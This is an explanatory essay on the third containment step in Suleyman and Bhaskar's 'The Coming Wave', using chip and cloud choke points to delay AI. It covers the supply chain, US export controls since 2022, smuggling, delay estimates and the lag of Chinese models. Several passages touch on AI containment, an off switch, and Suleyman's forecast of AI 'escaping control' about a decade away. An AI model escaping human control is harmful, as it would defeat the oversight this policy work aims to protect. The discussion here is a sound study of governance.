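# Choke points as a way to contain AI in Mustafa Suleyman's "The Coming Wave"

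## What does the book propose, and what is the delay for?

A choke point is a stage in a supply chain controlled by so few firms or states that a restriction there restricts everyone downstream. The supply chain for artificial intelligence (AI) has several, the best known being in the manufacture of advanced chips. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Suleyman and Bhaskar propose that governments use these choke points to slow the technology for a few years, giving regulators and those building defences time to catch up. The proposal is the third of ten steps in their plan for what they call containment.

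Mustafa Suleyman co-founded DeepMind, an AI company that Google later bought, in 2010. He left Google in 2022 to start Inflection AI, a maker of chatbots, and has run Microsoft's AI division since 2024. He wrote the book with Michael Bhaskar, a writer and publisher in Britain. It covers both AI and synthetic biology, the design and engineering of organisms, and some of its reasoning about delay comes from biosecurity.

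Suleyman and Bhaskar define containment as an overarching ability to control, limit and, "if need be", shut down technologies, whether they are still in the laboratory or already in use. This includes stopping a particular use, changing a direction of research, keeping a technology away from people who would do harm with it and, more rarely, shutting one down altogether. Choke points mainly affect access and pace.

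### Why containment looks impossible, and why they want it anyway

The pessimism comes first from history. Suleyman and Bhaskar argue that almost every foundational technology became cheaper and easier to use and then spread widely. They find only a few partial exceptions, including nuclear weapons, the moratoriums on biological and chemical weapons, and the 1987 Montreal Protocol, under which states phased out chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. These all concern narrow technologies, whereas AI is general, improves quickly, and attracts money, scientific ambition and rivalry between states. Suleyman and Bhaskar attribute the nuclear exception partly to deliberate policy among the nuclear powers and partly to the complexity and cost of the weapons. Advanced chips are also complex and costly to make, which is roughly the resemblance the third step relies on.

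Regulation alone does not solve the problem, because legislators need years to pass a law and AI changes from week to week. In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, an extract from the book, Suleyman (2023) points to the European Union's AI Act, which was proposed in 2021 and was not yet law when he wrote. Its first prohibitions applied only in February 2025, nearly four years after the proposal. A law that slow would take up most of a five-year window before it bound anybody. Faster drafting would not solve the other problem he raises, which is that every state wants both to restrain the technology and to be ahead in it.

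Suleyman and Bhaskar think giving up is no better. Without containment, they expect either a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, or a surveillance state that people accept out of fear of one. They think renouncing new technology would be dangerous too, because stagnant societies tend to collapse. They write that containment is "not possible in our current world", and the ten steps are an attempt to change that world enough to give containment a chance. They describe them as marginal gains and admit the steps might fail. This sets a fairly low standard for choke points, the third step. A critic would have to show that the delay was too short to matter, that it cost too much, or that nobody used it, not just that a restricted country eventually got the chips.

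The steps run outward like concentric circles, from the laboratory to society at large:

1. technical safety research, on the scale of an Apollo programme
2. audits of AI systems and other risky technology
3. choke points
4. makers, meaning that critics should help to build the technology and developers should put controls in from the start
5. businesses that join profit to a social purpose
6. governments that build, license and tax technology as well as regulating it
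7. alliances between states, with treaties and an international audit body
8. a culture in which engineers disclose failures
9. popular movements
10. coherence among the other nine

Suleyman and Bhaskar hold that no step is enough alone, and the choke-point step is the clearest example. They write that safety research and audits take time, "something we don't have". Restricting chips gives more time for that work and for the slower political steps further down the list, but it does not itself make any AI system safer.

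### The argument for delay

Suleyman and Bhaskar start by conceding that these technologies will eventually spread, since they do not think anyone can block an invention indefinitely. They claim only that the third step can delay the spread of AI.

For now, though, a handful of organisations control the inputs. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that developers use to train advanced models. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them, and ASML, in the Netherlands, supplies the machines that print the chips' finest features. Suleyman and Bhaskar count six companies that dominate large-scale cloud computing, the renting out of processing power over the internet. Only a few developers, notably DeepMind and OpenAI, can attempt to build AI that matches people at every kind of task. The book also lists experts, who are scarce, and raw materials such as rare earth elements.

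Some of these items are more useful than others to a government that wants to slow development. Customs officers can stop a chip or a machine at a border, but it is much harder to stop a researcher from changing employers. Other states can also restrict raw materials. In September 2023, Suleyman told Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that China had already responded to American chip restrictions with its own sanctions on some raw materials.

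Suleyman puts so much weight on the inputs partly because of how AI fares on a set of questions he offers for judging how containable a technology is. These include whether it has one use or many, whether its price is falling, and whether leadership in it brings a large strategic advantage. Most of the answers suggest that AI is hard to contain. AI looks easier to contain on the question about resource and engineering constraints, because chips need specialised and highly concentrated materials, machines and knowledge, which he says helps containment "in the near term".

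The next premise is that restricting the inputs slows the spread. Suleyman and Bhaskar claim only that governments can slow the wave "at least for some period of time and in some areas". Their main evidence is the October 2022 export controls (rules that forbid or license sales to foreign buyers), which they call "a live experiment". CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* describes how these controls stopped Nvidia and its rival AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China. The controls were eleven months old when the book came out, too recent to show much. Suleyman told Wiblin he guessed they had slowed China by 30 to 50 percent, since Chinese companies could make up for the weaker Nvidia chip still on sale to them by buying 50 percent more. He did not think this held them back a great deal, and he expected the serious effect to come with the next generation of chips,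 which China would not get at all.

The delay is useful only if somebody uses the time. Suleyman and Bhaskar want it for further containment strategies, extra safety measures, tests of an off switch, better defensive technologies, stronger states, better regulation and international alliances. Much of this is work for legislatures and diplomats, who play no part in causing the delay, and a shortage of chips in one country gives them no particular reason to start.

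The reasoning draws partly on Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who works on preventing engineered pandemics. His scheme has three parts: delay, detection and defence. Delay means limiting how many people can make a pandemic virus for as long as possible. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, which Suleyman and Bhaskar also recommend, is one way to do this. Detection means noticing an outbreak early enough to respond, and defence means protecting people from infection even after someone has released a virus. Delay is worthwhile in this scheme because it gives people time to build detection systems and defences, which keep working after the delay ends.

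The analogy with biosecurity is weaker here. A biosecurity planner can say fairly well what a defence against an airborne virus would consist of. For AI, Suleyman and Bhaskar name a reliable off switch as the highest-level challenge and say it is an open question how to build one for technology so widely distributed. Some of the delay would be spent on a problem that nobody yet knows how to solve, and nobody can tell whether the years available would be enough.

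Suleyman and Bhaskar describe this period as "the next five or so years", which runs from publication in September 2023 to about 2028. One reason to expect the opportunity to close is that models of a given ability keep getting smaller. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. According to the book, Inflection could match its performance with a system one twenty-fifth the size. By September 2023 Suleyman was telling Wiblin about models with similar abilities and 1.5 to 2 billion parameters, roughly a hundredth as many as GPT-3. But he added that the total computing needed for training had not fallen hugely, while the computing needed to run the finished model had fallen a lot. If that pattern holds, chip restrictions should stop constraining the use of AI well before they stop constraining the training of new systems.

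The five-year delay fits a little awkwardly with Suleyman's other forecasts. In the book, he expects AI to reach human-level performance across a very wide range of tasks within three years, so around 2026, well before the delay would end. Yet he told Wiblin that he saw no evidence of a need to slow the development of capabilities because of runaway systems. He put that danger about a decade away, while warning that people are bad at such estimates. On these dates, the delay would end around 2028, some five years before the danger of AI escaping control, but it would cover a period in which people could misuse capable models. The delay therefore makes most sense as protection against misuse. It helps against runaway systems only if the institutions and defences that people build during the delay are still adequate years after it ends.

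### China alone, or every developer?

The chapter on the ten steps introduces choke points, the third step, with the example of China. Suleyman and Bhaskar recall that Xi Jinping complained to Chinese scientists in September 2020 about reliance on imported devices, components and raw materials, and they present the American controls of October 2022 as what he had feared. They argue for applying choke points widely, not just against China, to regulate the pace at which anyone develops or releases the technology. Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* reports the same view from an interview in September 2023, saying that the thinking behind the controls on China could also apply at home, to limit who develops the most powerful AI.

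In other interviews that month, Suleyman described narrower versions. He spoke to Politico about limits on sales to China and other adversaries. This is denial, the use of a choke point to keep a rival from getting a technology. It leaves American developers free to go as fast as they like.

Suleyman made a different proposal to the Financial Times. Gordon (2023), in *U.S. should use Nvidia’s powerful chips as a ‘chokepoint’ to force adoption*, reports that he wanted the United States to require every buyer of Nvidia chips to accept "at least the voluntary commitments", and probably more. Seven companies, including Inflection, had made these commitments at the White House in July 2023. They included rigorous testing of models before release, investment in cybersecurity, and ways of identifying AI-generated content. Judging by the order in which Verdict quotes him, the "incredibly practical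 chokepoint" was this mandate rather than the chips themselves. The idea has some appeal, since Suleyman rated the chances of American legislation on AI as "very low", according to Gordon, and a condition on chip sales would reach foreign companies that no American statute on AI could easily bind.

Conditional supply means selling chips only to buyers who accept safety rules. It need not slow anybody, because a company that signs gets its chips straight away. Using the choke point to enforce rules requires that rules worth enforcing already exist, and the promises of July 2023 were rather general for that purpose. Conditional supply is a useful idea, but the book proposes using choke points to gain time until better rules exist.

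A general rate limit, which would slow all developers including American ones, fits the book's case for buying time best. It would also have restricted Suleyman's own company the most. When he spoke to Wiblin, Inflection was building one of the largest supercomputers in the world, and he expected it to train models 100 times larger than the current frontier within eighteen months. Listeners had asked how this was consistent with a call for delay. Suleyman answered that training runs of that size were not dangerous in themselves, that others would build such models whether or not he took part, and that the main threat to the state was "the proliferation of power". That answer supports restrictions on who gets advanced AI much better than it supports a limit on how fast the leading companies build it. He sounded more willing to accept a limit on speed when he spoke to Axios. He said he would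 rather governments acted too early and slowed some innovation, and that developers would welcome government involvement once models were 100 times larger than the frontier of the day, the scale he expected Inflection to reach within eighteen months.

Any of these versions would leave the United States with a great deal of power. In a passage on the limits of openness, which P2P Foundation's *Technological Containtment* reproduces, Suleyman accepts that stopping proliferation means real censorship, possibly well beyond national borders. He also accepts that people will at times see this, "perhaps rightly", as American hegemony. He thinks complete openness would be worse, but admits he is not always sure where the right balance lies.

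## How could control of chips and cloud computing slow AI down?

The United States has more power over the supply chain than any other country, but it could not control every choke point alone. Advanced AI chips also depend on companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, whose governments have their own powers over exports.

### From the lithography machine to the rented server

ASML's most advanced machines print circuits on silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and no other company sells such machines. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out that EUV lithography took decades and billions of dollars to develop, and that a rival would have to repeat most of that work and spending. They add that older machines might still make high-end chips, but significantly less efficiently. The Dutch government licenses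 ASML's exports. The United States also has some control over them, because its export law can reach foreign products that depend on American technology.

The machines go to foundries, companies that manufacture chips to other firms' designs. TSMC makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. A new plant takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer, and even TSMC's largest customers cannot shorten that by paying more. TSMC reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity in the past year. Its newest production process has no free capacity until after 2028. Taiwan controls TSMC's exports directly, and the United States can restrict them because the plants use American equipment.

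A processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed it data quickly. The 1990s had more than twenty significant memory producers, but now only Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make memory on a large scale. CNAS explains that these companies expand cautiously because earlier booms bankrupted their competitors, and SK Hynix's chief executive has said the present shortage could last until 2030. TSMC then joins the memory and processor in a single package, a method used for nearly every major AI chip.

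Chip design is the easiest stage for a newcomer to enter. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of graphics processors for data centres at over 90 percent, but that figure is from 2023 and leaves out the AI chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Anthropic now trains and runs its Claude models largely on Google's and Amazon's chips. A condition attached only to Nvidia's chips, as Suleyman proposed, would therefore miss some of the largest developers. A restriction at TSMC would be much harder to avoid, since Nvidia's competitors mostly depend on TSMC's plants too. The American government has direct authority over Nvidia, Google and Amazon.

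Finally, someone has to install the chips and give developers access to them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, the processing power for training and running models. OpenAI and Anthropic own little compute and rent most of what they use from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that about 75 percent of high-performance AI compute was in the United States in 2025 and less than 5 percent in the European Union. It estimates that a large data centre takes about 24 months to go from approval to operation in the United States and 42 months in Germany. A country that lost access to American clouds therefore could not quickly build its own, even if it had the chips.

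### Why regulate chips, and not data or algorithms?

Chips are physical objects, so an inspector can count them and work out from their specifications how much computing they can do. Training an advanced model takes tens of thousands of chips, plus the power and cooling to run them. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of the largest class existed in 2023. Whoever holds a chip can also stop others from using it, and two users cannot have the same processing time.

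Once somebody publishes an algorithm or a dataset, anyone can copy it for almost nothing. The American government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, and failed. Rationing researchers would conflict with civil liberties, and a government would have no good way to measure each researcher's contribution.

These advantages apply mainly to training. Sastry and colleagues concede that running a single copy of a trained model takes relatively little compute, so regulators would struggle to find out who was running one after a leak or a public release. Controls on chips therefore have to take effect before a model is trained, or at least before it is leaked or released.

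### Denial, conditions and a limit for everyone

Denying a country chips slows only that country's developers. It requires an export control, which the United States can impose under existing law, and the cooperation of any ally whose companies sell a substitute. Buyers can get around it by smuggling chips, ordering through subsidiaries elsewhere, or buying more of whatever weaker chip remains legal.

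While chips are scarce, denying them to one country may also speed up AI development in another. In March 2026, while uncertainty over the rules was holding up sales of its H200 chip to China, Nvidia moved manufacturing capacity at TSMC to its next generation of chips, which OpenAI, Google and other American firms had already ordered. CNAS treats this as a reason to deny chips to China, and it is one if the aim is an American lead. But the world still made about as many AI chips as before, so the move did little to slow the technology as a whole, which is the book's aim.

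A foreign company can also get around export controls by renting chips remotely. A rule that licenses shipments does not by itself stop the company from logging in to a data centre where the chips are legal. Renting can transfer computing power very quickly. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre from its competitor xAI, with the equivalent of about 300,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and none of the chips had to move. Closing this gap requires a law on remote access, or export licences that oblige the data centre's owner to check its customers. Even then, a customer can hide its identity with a shell company or split its work among several providers.

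Conditional supply would be easiest to enforce through the cloud, because a provider can cut off a customer the same day. A chip seller has little recourse if a buyer signs a safety commitment and ignores it after delivery. Sastry and colleagues discuss requiring cloud providers to report large training runs and building chips that could be disabled remotely, but caution that some such ideas still need basic research. Conditional supply would slow only those who refuse the rules or need time to meet them. An export licence can impose conditions on foreign buyers, but imposing them on sales within the United States would require either a new statute or the companies' consent.

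A general limit on the supply of new AI chips would slow every developer that needs them. Sastry and colleagues consider a yearly production quota, which would raise prices, hurt the buyers who can least afford the chips, and discourage investment in plants that might be needed later. Chipmakers would probably oppose it too. As an alternative, they describe a compute reserve, in which one or more governments would buy most of the leading chips at market prices and release them at a chosen rate. In one of their examples, the reserve's managers decide that AI is moving too fast, so they let buyers have half of what they ordered and hold the rest for at least six months. A reserve would preserve the incentive to build plants, but it would be very expensive, the stored chips would lose value, and whoever ran it would gain enormous power over the industry.

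Either version would need the agreement of the states where the plants are, and neither would affect the chips already sold, equivalent to about 20 million H100s at the end of 2025. Developers could also train capable models with less computation. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, a figure that regulators have used as a threshold. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that some took far fewer and that Anthropic wants the threshold lowered to 10²⁵. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) describes the disclosure as very bad news for any agreement that relies on monitoring large clusters. One reply noted that the disclosure covers only "most" of the models, so the strongest may have used more.

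### How long would the delay be? An illustration

The answer depends mostly on algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability, *C*. They then related it to training compute, *F*:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

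Here *k* is how much capability a developer gains from more compute, and *b* rises as methods improve. The estimate of *k*, 0.168, comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, and *b* is estimated to have risen by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, every year. The uncertainty ranges from no improvement to a fiftyfold fall, mainly because *k* was estimated from so few models. Among the models with the most efficient methods of their time, the central estimate was a ninefold fall each year, with a range of threefold to fortyfold.

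Suppose a control leaves a developer with a tenth of the compute required for a particular model. If efficiency improves sixfold a year and the developer can use every improvement, it can match that model after about 1.3 years (ln 10 / ln 6). The leader also advances during that time. If each developer's compute grows fourfold a year, and the restricted developer always has a tenth of the leader's, the leader's compute multiplied by its efficiency grows 24-fold a year. The restricted developer then trails by about 0.72 years (ln 10 / ln 24), or nine months.

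As a rough estimate, a tenfold cut in compute lowers capability by 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 units, on Ho and colleagues' scale. The best models were gaining 0.55 units a year, so the cut equals about eight and a half months of progress.

Fourfold growth is still about right for the leading companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock of compute tripled in 2025 and was likely to grow at a similar rate in 2026. More recently, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch's Josh You, found that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, though growth in spending is not the same as growth in operations. At the world's threefold rate, the delay is nearly ten months. The table gives the delay in months for a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute.

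| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute constant | Compute triples yearly | Compute quadruples yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 | 13 | 11 |
| 6-fold | 15 | 10 | 9 |
| 9-fold | 13 | 8 | 8 |
| 40-fold | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The delay stays short because the restricted developer's compute keeps growing. If a control froze that compute while the leader's kept quadrupling, the gap would start at nine months and widen by about five months a year, reaching two years by the end of the third year. If everyone's compute were frozen, progress would come only from the sixfold gains in efficiency. Five years would then bring about as much progress as 2.8 years at the old pace, so even this extreme version of a general rate limit would delay AI by only a little over two years across the book's five-year window.

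A freeze on compute might slow AI less than in the example above. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has said that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. In the example, efficiency supplies only 56 percent of the growth. If its share is larger, a freeze would leave more of the progress untouched.

Progress may also have sped up since Ho and colleagues made their estimate. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures on how well its models predict text before any further training. Their prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. That does not translate directly into capability, and the figures alone don't show how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from more compute. *AI R&D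 Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's capabilities are advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Doubling the pace in the nine-month example would cut the delay to a little over four months. This apparent speed-up came in a year when chips were scarce, although the supply of compute was still growing fast.

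Other omissions make the formula's delay too short. The formula assumes that a developer with few chips benefits fully from every new method, but Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many methods help little in small training runs and more in large ones. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with each year's public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. They found a 12-fold gain in efficiency from better data and a 3.7-fold gain from better models. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose a bit less than twofold a year, far below sixfold, though they tested only the first stage of training and used fairly easy benchmarks.

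Some developers do much better than that. Magic, an American start-up that is short of chips, matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, with about a fiftieth of the compute, according to Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). At sixfold a year, a saving that large would take more than two years. The best closed models may be more efficient than DeepSeek's, which anyone can download, but a tenfold shortage of chips would not have kept Magic from matching DeepSeek.

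The formula also assumes that methods improve at the same rate however few chips a developer has. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, which need chips, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, still describes compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, a developer with the same staff and a tenth of the compute would progress at about 35 percent of its normal speed. If it had to find every improvement itself, it would need about 3.6 years to make up a tenfold shortage, instead of 1.3. Few developers are that isolated, since they can read papers, hire from competitors and study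 models that others have released. The more the leading companies keep their methods secret, the closer a restricted developer's delay comes to 3.6 years.

Having fewer chips also limits how much a developer can use a model, even one as good as its rival's. With a tenth of the rival's chips, it can run only about a tenth as many copies.

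## Have US export controls bought time since 2022?

At the end of 2025, China had roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute, about the same shortage as in the illustration above. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies this share by estimating that smuggled chips made up a third of China's compute and 3 percent of the world's. China would probably have trailed the United States even without export controls, because American companies spend far more on data centres. The rules have also changed so often since October 2022 that the book's "live experiment" is several experiments, some lasting only months.

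### What the rules covered, and when

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. According to its notice, BIS (2022), the rule added advanced chips and computers containing them to the control list. It also required licences for goods going to supercomputers and chip plants in China, and extended controls to more goods made abroad with American technology. The restrictions on chipmaking tools applied to Chinese plants making logic chips of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or newer (smaller numbers mean newer generations).

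A chip needed a licence if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and also had a performance score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia needed to get under only one of the limits, so it slowed the links between chips without changing the processor.

| Nvidia chip | Score | Link speed (GB/s) | Sale to China |
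|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | restricted from 2022 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | restricted from 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | legal until October 2023 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | legal until April 2025, allowed again that July |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | case-by-case licences from January 2026 |

When *The Coming Wave* came out, then, a Chinese company could still legally buy a chip that calculated as fast as the H100.

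In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test and added one for performance relative to chip area. It also began requiring notice of some sales just below the threshold, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains in *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has 15 percent of the H100's score but faster memory, so it is much better at running models than at training them. Japan had introduced its own controls on chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands had done the same in September.

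The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have changed the US export controls most. It required licences for advanced chips worldwide but gave easier access to buyers and countries that accepted certain safety and security measures, which is close to conditional supply, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Most of its requirements were due to take effect on 15 May 2025, but the Trump administration announced on 13 May that it would not enforce them. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed the rule and confirmed that BIS had never enforced it, so there is no evidence on how conditional supply would have worked.

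As a side effect, the withdrawal left an opening for about a year for Chinese companies to buy advanced chips through their operations abroad, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences for such sales but let data centres go on using the chips they already had.

The United States reversed its policy on direct sales to China twice. The administration required licences for the H20 in April 2025 and relented in July, but the Chinese government then restricted imports of the chip. In December President Trump agreed to sales of the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's score. The resulting rule replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review, and Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists conditions that include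 adequate supply in the United States and checks on customers. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the rule could allow sales of up to a million chips, with about four times the total computing power of the chips China could make in 2026 (IFP (2026)). Yet Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, found that deliveries were still negligible in July 2026 and that officials in both Washington and Beijing were scrutinising them, so the restriction that year came partly from China.

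The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and covers rented computing power. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any overseas data centre that it knows will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined score of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. BIS also extended the licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion, though buyers with American parent companies are exempt. The research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled since then, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Any effect on Chinese models will take longer to appear.

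### China's own chips

The best evidence of delay is in manufacturing. SMIC, China's leading foundry, has no EUV machines, so it has to print fine features in several passes with older equipment, which is slower and ruins more chips. In August 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, and *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023) concluded that the controls were failing. The paper was right that SMIC could make such a chip, but SMIC has found it much harder to make millions of large AI processors and then move to smaller features.

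In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, compared US and Chinese chip output in autumn 2025. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, was slightly worse than an H100 by its specifications and probably much worse in practice. Nvidia's best was about four times as powerful. According to the companies' published plans, Nvidia's chip of late 2027 would have 26 times the performance of Huawei's. Huawei would need to make about 200 million chips that year to equal Nvidia's output. By McGuire's generous assumptions, that would take 11 million silicon wafers, compared with TSMC's total production of about 17 million a year.

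McGuire helped run the policy he was defending, and company plans change, but the Institute for Progress figure supports the same conclusion. If a million H200s are four times China's yearly output, China can make the equivalent of about 250,000 a year. That is under 1 percent of the compute the world would add in 2026 if its total stock tripled again.

Some of this delay comes from restrictions that predate the October 2022 rule. In 2019 Huawei designed an AI chip that was, on paper, the most powerful in the world, and TSMC manufactured it. American restrictions cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, and the Dutch had already stopped EUV sales to China by then. McGuire says that Huawei made no AI chips between the cut-off and 2024, and that the one it made then was substantially worse.

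Chinese developers have complained about the shortage. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that money had never been a problem for his company and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. Executives may exaggerate a shortage to win government support, but DeepSeek's trouble with Huawei's chips is harder to explain that way. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) found that only two of the models it counted as developed entirely in China were trained on Chinese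 chips.

### Smuggled chips and disguised orders

If Chinese developers still trained mostly on American chips, many of those chips were getting past the controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods, one based on indictments and press investigations into missing chips, and the other on the number of dealers in China and how much each sold. The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter is detected, partly by analogy with tax evasion.

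Two cases account for most of the documented total. American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a front company, though they explicitly trace only $510 million worth to China in the indictment. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them in Megaspeed's data centres. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he believed that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). NPR described this as his first such acknowledgement (*What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). In his written statement, Huang (2026) denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to anyone it believed was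 diverting them, and said that no company could stop smuggling alone.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggling gave China about 50% more compute than it would otherwise have had. Under the earlier formula, that shortens a nine-month delay by only about six weeks. The effect is larger if one or two leading developers got most of the smuggled chips.

A separate failure occurred at TSMC. Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million dies, the bare pieces of silicon inside a chip, for Huawei's Ascend processors. Huawei had ordered them through intermediaries. Each Ascend 910C contains two dies, so this was enough for about a million chips, several times what the Commerce Department thought Huawei could make in a year. McGuire points out that this was a serious lapse in enforcement, but also that the more of Huawei's chips came from TSMC,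 the fewer SMIC must have been able to make.

Renting overseas compute, which was generally legal until November 2026, was the easiest option, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes this compute.

### Why are Chinese models only a few months behind?

DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, is weak evidence of what the company could have done with H20s alone, because it was trained on H800s, a product of the loophole that BIS closed in October 2023. It is still the usual evidence that the controls failed. Its technical report describes a final training run on 2,048 H800s that cost about $5.6 million at rental prices, excluding earlier research and experiments. The engineering was impressive given the constraint. DeepSeek used low-precision arithmetic and a design that activates only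 a small part of the model for each word. It also set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on every chip to manage communication, which helped it cope with the H800's slower links.

The gap has narrowed since. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, measures how long open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, take to match closed ones. The lag was nearly ten months for V3 and 3.4 months for the best open-weight model of mid-2026. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December. The gap looks wider in some dangerous skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a lag of about half a year in cybersecurity. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was six to twelve months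 behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

The three-month lag is not a reliable measure of the delay caused by the controls, because lags between models depend heavily on skill and on what a company chooses to build and release. In Raschka's comparison, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Amazon has its own chips and cloud, so a lack of compute can hardly explain why it trailed Moonshot.

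Copying also keeps the gap small. A developer can train its model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation, and skip much of the work of discovering how to produce them. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges with Claude. Published research also helps followers in both countries. A shortage of compute should therefore do more to stop a developer from taking the lead than to stop it from following a few months behind, at least while the leaders keep releasing their models.

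The bigger difficulty is that nobody can observe how China would have done without export controls. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* credits Moonshot with competing with Anthropic and OpenAI on "far, far fewer resources". With ten times the chips, Moonshot might have caught up with or overtaken them, or it might have used the chips to serve more customers. The evidence supports a large effect of the controls on the amount of compute in China, but the size of their effect on the quality of its best models is unknown.

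Whatever its cause, the gap matters for the book's purpose because it is how long it takes after a capability's first release before anyone can download it. Three to seven months is enough time to fix a lot of vulnerable software, but not to pass a law.

### Lost sales, substitution and rare earths

Nvidia told investors in May 2025 that the new H20 licence requirement had led to a $4.5 billion charge and would cost it about $8 billion in sales in the following quarter. That loss has since become a weaker objection to the controls, because buyers outside China now want more chips than TSMC can make.

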